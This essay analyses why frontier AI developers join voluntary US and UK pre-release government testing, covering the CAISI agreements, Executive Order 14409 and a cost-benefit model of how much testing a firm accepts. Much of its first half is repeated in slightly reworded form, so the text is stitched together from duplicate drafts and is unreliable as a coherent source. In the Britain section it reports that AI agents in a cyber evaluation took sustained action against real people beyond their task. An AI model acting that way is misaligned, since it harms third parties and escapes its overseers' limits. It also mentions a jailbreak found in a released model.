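# Why AI developers volunteer for government testing that offers no legal relief

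## Government testing of AI models before release, and who takes part

Government bodies in the United States and Britain test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both test whether a new model could, for example, help someone break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers take part voluntarily, as neither country has a law that requires them to hand over a model.

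NIST wrote in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement of 5 May 2026, that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Testers want them removed because refusals hide what the model can do, and a determined attacker may find a way around them anyway. The government therefore often receives a more dangerous version than customers will get, at a time when competitors would pay a lot to see either.

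Nearly all the big AI developers take part in government testing before release, though a developer that does so still faces every statute and every possible lawsuit it faced before. This is also true of the newest American scheme, which President Trump ordered in June 2026 in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under its closing provisions, the order creates no enforceable "right or benefit" for anyone. Nearly every executive order includes that sentence, so it isn't a refusal aimed at AI developers, but it applies here too. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, note that the order also contemplates no penalties for companies that stay out.

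### Four terms

*Regulator-led testing* means testing of a model by a government body or under its direction, whether or not that body can make binding rules. The word "regulator" is slightly too strong for CAISI and UK AISI, which cannot make such rules. They can test models, report what they find and publish advice. In December 2026, for example, NIST was inviting comments on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from using a model. Developers will not be required to follow the final version.

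*Pre-deployment testing* is testing before a developer releases a model to the public or customers. *Legal relief* is any reduction in a company's legal duties or legal risk in return for taking part, such as an exemption, fewer inspections, a lower penalty, or protection from lawsuits.

*Depth of testing* means how much access, time and freedom the testers have, and whether their findings can change or delay a release. One company might lend the government its finished product for three days, while another lends a version without safeguards for a month and waits for the results before setting a launch date. Both have joined, but only the second has accepted testing that could delay its release. Whether a firm joins and how much testing it then accepts are separate questions, possibly with separate answers, and a list of signatories only helps answer the first.

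### From the 2023 pledges to CAISSI

American pre-release testing began in 2023, when, as Levi and colleagues recount, the Biden White House secured voluntary commitments from leading developers to test the safety and security of their systems before public release. The government had no laboratory of its own to do this testing, but later that year the Commerce Department announced one, the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

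The next administration disliked much of what its predecessor had done about AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The headline of his statement, on the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page, describes the new center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science." ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the complaint behind the change, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." Lutnick also narrowed the institute's focus. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the center was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and to look for malign foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

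A reader in mid-2025 could reasonably have guessed that voluntary testing was on its way out. It grew instead. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships (presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic) to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement gives the main terms:

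- CAISI may evaluate models before they are public, assess them again after release, and do related research with the developer.
- Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and they give feedback through a group of interagency specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce.
- Testing may take place in classified environments.
- Information flows in both directions, and any improvement that a developer makes to its product as a result is voluntary.

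The announcement gives CAISI no power to delay a release or require a fix. If a tester finds a serious flaw, the developer decides what to do about it.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. The agreements were therefore in use, which is not guaranteed when agreements are voluntary. But NIST counted assessments made before and after release together, so the total does not show how many took place before release. NIST also did not report how long each evaluation lasted or how many led a developer to change anything.

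The center has since changed its name again. NIST's current official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses "SI" in place of "AI" throughout. The reason is probably an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". Friesen (2024) attributes NASA's own change of vocabulary to that order in *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explainer revised in November 2026. The older name, CAISI, is still more familiar.

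The center's work is much the same under its new name. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and compares American systems with those of adversaries. NIST also assigns it to represent the US abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. This duty is unusual for a testing laboratory and is one reason some people doubt the center's independence.

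### Who has signed

Five developers have announced agreements with the American center: OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026.

Meta was the lone holdout among major US developers, according to *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026). The article, published on 24 June 2026, relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration was pushing the company to submit its models. An agreement seemed close, and an article published the same day was headlined *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026), but Meta's participation remains unconfirmed. The company had already promised to have its models tested when it signed the 2023 White House pledges.

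The episode also shows that companies can face pressure to join voluntary testing. Without invoking any statute, officials told one company that they wanted it to join, and the press was soon describing it as the last company that hadn't.

CAISI also tests some models whose developers have no agreement with it. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, and NIST later published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. Both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI needed no permission. An agreement adds access to models before release, to models that a company never lets out of its own data centers, and to versions whose safeguards the developer has removed. Without agreements, a government could still test an open-weight model the day after launch, or a closed one as an ordinary customer would, but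 it would be testing later and with less access.

As of June, five companies were taking part and one major company, Meta, was not. Comparing members with non-members can't show much about motives, because the group is too small and Meta differs from the other five in too many ways. Evidence about why companies volunteer has to come partly from older programs with hundreds of members and a record of who declined.

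### The framework ordered in June 2026

Each CAISI agreement is a contract of sorts between one office and one company. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed a more general measure, Executive Order 14409. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, recounts that Trump was set to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its wider release. Some industry officials had pushed for a limit of 14 days, and the signed order set it at 30.

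The scheme was voluntary in both versions, so any company that objected to the 90-day period could have declined to take part. Industry officials fought over its length anyway, which suggests they expected that declining would be awkward or that the voluntary period would become customary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut a "minor win" for the technology industry and thought the rest of the order was substantially unchanged.

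The process the White House set out starts with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models. It measures advanced cyber capabilities, which presumably include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop it, in consultation with other offices. The benchmark does not cover biological and chemical risks, which CAISI does examine.

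A model whose cyber capabilities reach a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The benchmark is classified, so developers can't look up the threshold, but the framework lets them approach the government while a model is still in development to learn whether it qualifies. Officials may also share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

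If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so on its terms alone a developer who offered two days would also be taking part. The period is counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the release to everyone else. Access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These protect the developer's secrets while the government has the model, but they don't otherwise improve the developer's legal position.

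The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together, with the aim of giving defenders a head start. A model that is very good at finding holes in software can help a bank or water utility patch its systems, and it helps more if attackers don't have it yet. A separate part of the order requires officials to make it easier for bodies such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so more than 30 days could pass between the government's first access to a model and its public launch. Levi and colleagues advise customers waiting for new models to prepare for possible delays.

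The order includes no later step at which anyone may stop the release, and no procedure for what happens if the testers find something alarming in the first week. Section 3(c) also states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers some reassurance, but the clause only limits what officials may do under that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president can replace the order with another. Levi and colleagues point to the European Union, whose AI Act already places binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models, with significant penalties.

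As written, the framework gives testers early access and some time, but it does not change who decides whether to release a model. The testing is moderately deep and may find problems, but its findings are not guaranteed to affect what happens next.

CAISI's role is unclear. The order doesn't mention it. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, but BGR found that the secretary was added only after the May draft. CAISI describes itself as leading unclassified evaluations, which suggests that the NSA handles the secret cyber benchmark and the Commerce Department handles the rest. But the May agreements also allow for classified testing, so a developer with a strong new model may well deal with both.

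### A finished framework that outsiders could not read

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* calculated the deadline as 1 August 2026. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that the framework was final, according to an official. The White House did not publish the document. It also withheld the testing metrics and the date companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

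Secrecy about the benchmark is easy to defend, since a public list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would interest hackers, and developers could train their models to the test. There is less reason to keep the framework secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but that the White House chose to withhold the framework document even though it is unclassified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

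Those three already had the most contact with government testers. Stan (2026) reported on 9 September, in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. By then, a coalition from both left and right was asking for the framework to be published. The complaint in Stan's title seems fair to me, though "advantage" may be too strong a word for an invitation to have one's model inspected. At the least, a small developer had no public copy of the terms on which it might volunteer.

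## Government testing of AI models before release, and who takes part

Government bodies in the United States and Britain test some of the most capable AI models before the public can use them. The companies that train these models, known as frontier developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Their staff try to find out whether a new model could help someone do things like break into computer networks or make a biological or chemical weapon. Developers cooperate voluntarily, and neither country has a law requiring them to hand over a model.

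In *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (5 May 2026), NIST wrote that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests, so these versions are more dangerous than the ones customers will get. Testers want the safeguards removed because refusals hide what a model can do, and a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals anyway.

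Nearly all the big developers take part in government testing, although they still face every statute and every possible lawsuit they faced before. The same is true under the newest American scheme, which President Trump ordered in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under its closing provisions, the order creates no enforceable "right or benefit" for anyone. Presidents put that sentence in nearly every executive order, so it isn't a deliberate refusal to help AI developers, but it applies to them too. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, an analysis for the law firm Skadden, that the order sets no penalties for companies that stay out.

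### Four terms

*Regulator-led testing* means testing of a model by a government body or under its direction, whether or not that body can make binding rules. CAISI and UK AISI cannot make binding rules, so the word "regulator" fits them only loosely. They can test models, report what they find and publish advice. In December 2026, for example, NIST was inviting comments on draft voluntary practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability to do harm that a person gains from using a model.

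*Pre-deployment testing* is testing before a developer releases a model to the public or to customers. *Legal relief* is any reduction in legal duties or exposure that a company receives for taking part in testing, such as an exemption, fewer inspections, a lower penalty, or protection from lawsuits.

*Depth of testing* means how much access, time and freedom the testers have, and whether their findings can change or delay a release. One company might lend the government its finished product for three days, while another lends a version without safeguards for a month and waits for the results before setting a launch date. Both have joined, but only the second has accepted testing that could prevent its launch. Whether a firm joins and how much testing it accepts are separate questions that may have different answers, and a list of signatories shows only which firms joined.

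### From the 2023 pledges to CAISSI

American pre-release testing began with voluntary commitments. In 2023, as Levi and colleagues recount, the Biden White House got leading developers to agree to test the safety and security of their systems before public release. The government had no AI testing body of its own at that point, but the Commerce Department announced one, the US AI Safety Institute, later that year. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release.

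The next administration disliked much of what its predecessor had done about AI. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become CAISI. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page still carries the headline of his statement, which promises a "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" center. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* quotes the complaint behind the change, that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security." According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick said the center would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and would look for malign foreign influence arising from adversaries' AI systems.

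A reader in mid-2025 could reasonably have guessed that voluntary testing was on its way out. It grew instead. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships (presumably those with OpenAI and Anthropic) to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement includes these terms:

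- CAISI may evaluate models before they are public, assess them again after release, and do related research.
- Evaluators from across government may take part, and they give feedback through a group of interagency specialists called the TRAINS Taskforce.
- Testing may take place in classified environments.
- The two sides share information, and any improvement that a developer makes to its product as a result is voluntary.

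The improvements are voluntary. Nothing in the announcement lets CAISI delay a release or require a repair, so if a tester finds a serious flaw, the developer decides what to do about it.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. The figure shows that the agreements were in use, which isn't guaranteed when agreements are voluntary. It is weaker evidence of pre-deployment testing, because NIST appears to have counted assessments from before and after release together. NIST also did not report how long the evaluations lasted or how many led a developer to change anything.

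The center has since changed its name again. Its current official description, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses "SI" in place of "AI" almost throughout. The reason is probably an executive order of 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024; revised November 2026) gives that order as the reason for NASA's own change of vocabulary.

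The center's job is much the same under its new name. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assesses both American and adversaries' AI systems. NIST also has it represent the US abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an unusual duty for a testing body.

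### Who has signed

The American center has announced agreements with five developers: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

Meta was conspicuously absent. On 24 June 2026, *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the Trump administration was pushing Meta to submit its models, and called the company the lone holdout among major US developers. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported the same pressure that day, and its headline suggests that a deal was close, but Meta's participation remains unconfirmed. Meta had promised to test its models when it signed the 2023 White House pledges.

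The episode also shows that companies can face government pressure to join a "voluntary" program. Officials pressed one company to join without relying on any statute, and news coverage soon described it as the last holdout.

CAISI also tests models from developers that have no testing agreement with it. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST, and later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June. CAISI needed no permission because both are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An agreement allows a government to start testing before launch, and the developer can remove the model's safeguards for the tests. Without one, the government can still test an open-weight model the day after launch, or a closed model as an ordinary customer would.

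As of June, five companies had joined and one major company, Meta, had not. Comparing members with non-members reveals little about motives, because the group is too small and Meta differs from the other five in too many ways. Some of the evidence about why companies volunteer has to come from older programs in other industries, with hundreds of members and a record of who declined.

### The framework ordered in June 2026

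CAISI makes its agreements with one company at a time. On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a more general arrangement in Executive Order 14409. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says that Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. That draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before its wider release. Some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows 30.

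The scheme was voluntary in both versions, so any company that found 90 days too long could have declined to take part. Industry officials still fought over the length of the window, which suggests that they expected declining to be awkward, or expected the voluntary period to become customary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the signed version a "minor win" for the technology industry because of the shorter window, and thought the rest of the order was substantially unchanged.

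The White House's process starts with a classified benchmark (a standard way of scoring models) for advanced cyber capabilities, which presumably include finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop it, in consultation with other offices. The benchmark does not cover biological and chemical risks, which CAISI does examine.

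The director of the NSA, after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials, determines whether a model's cyber capabilities reach the threshold that makes it a "covered frontier model". The benchmark is classified, so developers can't look up the threshold. Under the framework, however, a developer may ask the government whether a model qualifies while it is still in development, and officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

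If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The order sets no minimum, so on its terms alone a developer who offered two days would also be taking part. The period runs up to the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the release to everyone else. The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. These requirements protect the developer's secrets while the government has the model, but they don't excuse the developer from any legal duty.

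The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The aim is to give defenders a head start, so that a bank or a water utility can use a model that is very good at finding holes in software to patch its systems before attackers have the model. Trump also told officials in the order to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the time between when the government first gets access and the public launch could exceed 30 days. Levi and colleagues advise customers to prepare for possible delays in getting new models.

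The order does not let anyone stop a release at any step, and it contains no procedure for what happens if testers find something alarming in the first week. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This gives developers only limited reassurance, because the clause restricts only what officials may do under this section of the order. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and a president can replace one executive order with another. Levi and colleagues contrast the American approach with that of the European Union, whose AI Act already places binding obligations on providers of general-purpose models, with significant penalties.

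As written, the framework gives testers early access to a model and some time to examine it, which may be enough to find serious problems. The developer still decides whether to release the model and whether to act on what the testers find.

CAISI's role is unclear, and the order doesn't name it. The lead agencies must consult several officials, including the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST. BGR found that the secretary was added only after the May draft. NIST describes the renamed center as leading unclassified evaluations, which suggests that the NSA handles the secret cyber benchmark and the Commerce Department much of the rest. But the May agreements also allow for classified testing, so a developer with a strong new model may well deal with both the NSA and the Commerce Department.

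### A finished framework that outsiders could not read

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts the deadline for the framework at 1 August 2026. On 3 August, CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official said the framework was final. The White House did not publish the document. It also withheld the testing metrics and when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

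Secrecy about the benchmark is easy to defend, because a public list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would interest hackers, and developers could train their models specifically for those tasks. Secrecy about the framework is harder to defend. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not, and that the White House had not released it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

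All three already had agreements with CAISI. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported on 9 September that the preview largely left out open-source developers. By then, a coalition from both left and right wanted the text published. The title's complaint has some merit, though "advantage" may be a strong word for an invitation to submit a model for inspection. At the least, a small developer could not read the terms on which it might volunteer, because they were not public. The text was still unpublished a day later, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

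In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (9 October 2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, leaving no qualified outsider to catch a mistake. Liu also found no established criteria for who may be a trusted partner. Liu proposed bringing in federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors and having NIST publish criteria for partners. Until the text is public, the order is the main evidence of how deep this testing goes, and the real terms could be stricter or looser.

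### Britain

UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models for safety and security risks before release. It too depends on developers' consent, but Levi and colleagues see a "more institutionalized government role" there than in the American framework. It works with its American counterpart on some projects and publishes findings about the field as a whole in its Frontier AI Trends Report. Testing also carries its own dangers. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, had taken sustained action against real people during a cyber evaluation, well beyond their assigned task. The testers had given the agents internet access to mirror the tools of a real attacker. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, dated 1 October 2026, explains that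 staff paused their highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring evaluations in real time and reassessed how they design them. The institute was then able to resume most of its evaluation work.

The table sets the British arrangement beside the two American ones.

| Program | Who tests | Access | What the public sees | What the developer receives in law |
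|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (US, since 2024) | CAISI, with evaluators from other agencies | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Announcements, guidance and some assessments, including those of Chinese open-weight models | No relief |
| Framework under Executive Order 14409 (US, finished August 2026) | Federal agencies; the NSA director decides which models qualify | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The order; the benchmark and threshold are classified, and the framework was unpublished on 10 September 2026 | No relief and no enforceable right; confidentiality terms protect its secrets |
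| UK AISI testing | UK AISI | Models before release, by voluntary arrangement | A trends report, blog posts and an incident report | No relief |

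## What joining costs a developer, and how much testing it will accept

A developer that lets a government test an unreleased model spends time on the testing, assigns some of its best staff to it, and gives up some control over its secrets. The developer must decide whether to join and, if the program leaves the amount of testing open, how much to accept.

Let *d* stand for the depth of testing, B(d) for what testing to that depth is worth to the firm, and C(d) for what it costs. Both compare joining with staying out. The firm joins if

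B(d) ≥ C(d)

This is the participation condition. The comparison with staying out matters because refusing may have disadvantages too. If officials would make trouble for a company that declined, avoiding that trouble counts towards B(d).

A firm that is free to choose its own testing depth picks the *d* that maximizes B(d) − C(d). If depth can vary smoothly, this is the point where a little more testing adds as much cost as benefit, or B′(d) = C′(d). The firm stops there because further testing would add more to its costs than to its benefits, even though deeper testing might still leave it better off than staying out of the program and might be worth a lot to the public.

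Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, formally model the first decision for a market that companies must pay to enter. A company pays a fee, the regulator tests its model, and the company gets a license whose value depends on the result. It enters only if the best license it can expect is worth more than the fee. A well-designed scheme sets the values so that companies that meet the standard expect a profit, while the others expect a loss and stay away. Under voluntary testing, a frontier developer can skip the test and still sell its model, so the benefit of joining has to come from something other than a license.

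Their main theorem also shows that a regulator can sort companies perfectly only if every random mixture of failing models also counts as failing. This condition usually doesn't hold when a company must pass several tests at once. Suppose one model fails the first test and another fails the second. A company that switches between them at random may get an average that passes both. The regulator can prevent this by being stricter, but it will then reject some companies that meet the standard.

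### An invented example: a badge worth $30 million

Here is an example with made-up numbers. A government offers a badge to any developer that lets it test a model. The badge is worth $30 million to the developer, perhaps because customers like it, whether the testing is shallow or deep. Shallow testing costs the developer $5 million and gives it no new information. Deep testing costs $60 million but yields information worth $40 million, such as which flaws to fix before criminals find them.

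| Testing | Badge | Information | Cost | Net gain to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | $30m | $0 | $5m | $25m |
| Deep | $30m | $40m | $60m | $10m |

If the program offers both shallow and deep testing, the firm picks shallow testing and gains $15 million more than it would from deep testing. If the program offers only deep testing, the firm still joins, because it still gains $10 million. The government can therefore get deep testing from the same firm, for the same badge, by removing the shallow option.

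Making the badge more valuable doesn't do this. At $100 million, shallow testing nets $95 million and deep testing $80 million, so the firm still prefers shallow by $15 million. But the badge can't be dropped either. Without it, deep testing would cost $60 million for $40 million of information, and the firm would stay out. A program that wants deep testing therefore needs a minimum depth as well as a reward. (It could also keep both options and make the badge for deep testing worth over $15 million more than the other one, which comes to much the same thing.)

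A minimum depth can keep out firms that would have accepted shallow testing. A second firm whose deep testing costs $75 million, for example, would lose $5 million by joining, so it stays out. The government has to guess these costs, and firms have an incentive to exaggerate them.

Some developers have given the testers much more than the arithmetic above predicts. Neither American program has a published minimum, so by that arithmetic developers should give as little as they can. The actual burden of joining helps explain when they give more.

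### Delay

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI launched in the summer of 2026, is the best-documented case of testing that held up a release. OpenAI had been showing the model to the government for a month before the launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The company thought it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer or the release to start with only about 20 companies. Stan (2026), in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, traced the government's request to restrict the launch to conversations with two White House offices, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

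The limited preview began on 26 June, and the general release followed thirteen days later, on 9 July. The month of earlier previews was probably a much smaller burden on OpenAI than those thirteen days. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company itself spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in the model and strengthening its protections. Government testing need not delay a release if it runs alongside such work, but it does if it starts when the product is ready to sell.

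OpenAI disliked the arrangement and did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", but it went along because it saw "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". This fits the participation condition, though the benefit is unusual. OpenAI accepted a restricted launch because it expected a full launch sooner that way. A White House official, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), denied that the government had approved anything, saying "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. That is formally correct, but the general release came only after additional testing and meetings with officials, so testing affected the launch even though the testers had no power to stop it.

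The company also lost some control over who gets early access to its models. In July, The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relayed a CNBC report that the government would have to explicitly approve the lists of early-access partners for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The White House again called participation voluntary.

Anthropic recently chose to delay its newest model by six weeks to develop new protections, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Six weeks is longer than the 30 days in the executive order, so a 30-day wait can't be ruinous for a leading developer. But this comparison slightly understates the burden of government testing, because Anthropic could decide when its own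 delay would end, whereas OpenAI in June had to plan a launch around a review with no settled timetable.

Holding back finished models also does not slow the frontier of development. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes the policy for this, but it helps the developer, which can keep training its next model while it loses some weeks of sales. David Sacks, the former AI czar, worried about the sales, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that limits on access to the best American models could undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race.

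### Staff and secrets

CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts who stayed in Washington to answer questions. Anthropic has promised the government more. According to GovConWire, its commitments include technical staff to support tests before release, and dedicated teams and computing power for joint research. A company that investors value at close to a trillion dollars can afford the salaries, but sparing the staff is harder, because the people who can explain a new model to a government tester are often the ones preparing it for launch. A small developer would need to send some of the same kinds of experts and has fewer of them.

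The risk of losing secrets is more worrying. A developer's most valuable possession is its model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy can run the model without permission and strip out its safeguards. Developers can avoid handing over the weights by letting testers send questions to a model that stays on the company's own computers. Singh and colleagues note that trade-secret protections often limit regulators to this kind of "black-box" access, in which they see only how a model behaves.

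That solution works less well as testing gets deeper. If the testers' questions are classified, the government won't want them passing through a company's computers, so the company may have to move the model to government computers. The CAISI agreements that NIST announced already allow for classified testing. If the model were stolen in a version without its safeguards, the thief would have something more dangerous than the public product.

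There is little evidence of actual leaks, and what there is concerns a contractor. The AI Track's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.5-Cyber for Vetted Security Teams, Racing Anthropic’s Mythos* mentions that Anthropic was investigating reported unauthorized access to its Claude Mythos model through an outside vendor. That case gives developers a reason to limit the number of outsiders with access, which a testing agency increases, but it isn't evidence that government testers are careless. The British incident of August 2026, in which AI agents acted against real people during a cyber evaluation, is evidence that a tester can also lose control of a model without anyone stealing it.

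### A damaging result

Anthropic released two closely related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Three days later the Commerce Department restricted them under export controls. InfoQ (2026) cites reports that Amazon's security team had told the White House about a "jailbreak" in Fable 5, a way of getting past its safeguards. The order banned use by foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, wherever they were. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

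The suspension lasted more than two weeks. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let Anthropic supply Mythos to over 100 American companies and federal agencies, and then relaxed the controls altogether. The suspension left Anthropic without its flagship product while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, in a close race with OpenAI to do so first.

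A developer could draw opposite lessons from this. The pessimistic one is that officials who learn of a weakness may act on it. CAISI belongs to the same department that imposed the controls and works with evaluators from other agencies, so a developer can't assume that a finding will stay with the people who made it. Test results may also matter in a lawsuit. These risks make deep testing riskier for the developer than shallow testing, because it is more likely to find a weakness.

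The other lesson is that avoiding government testers does not keep a flaw hidden. Another company reported this one when customers were already using the model. If a tester had found it in May, Anthropic might have fixed it quietly before launch. Anthropic seems to have leaned towards this view, since it promised in its account of the episode to cooperate more closely with the US government on new testing before release. But it made that promise as the government lifted the controls, when it had strong reasons to sound agreeable, so the promise is weak evidence of what it would have chosen freely.

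### Who the testers answer to

Developers also have to consider who will see the results and what those people want. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that officials at CAISSI (formerly CAISI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Its sources were two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The center had no permanent leader. One director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets.

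In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a more specific report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. OpenAI's conversations with Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices led to the restricted launch of GPT-5.6. If the move goes ahead, senior testing officials will report to the same offices that may ask a developer to hold back a model.

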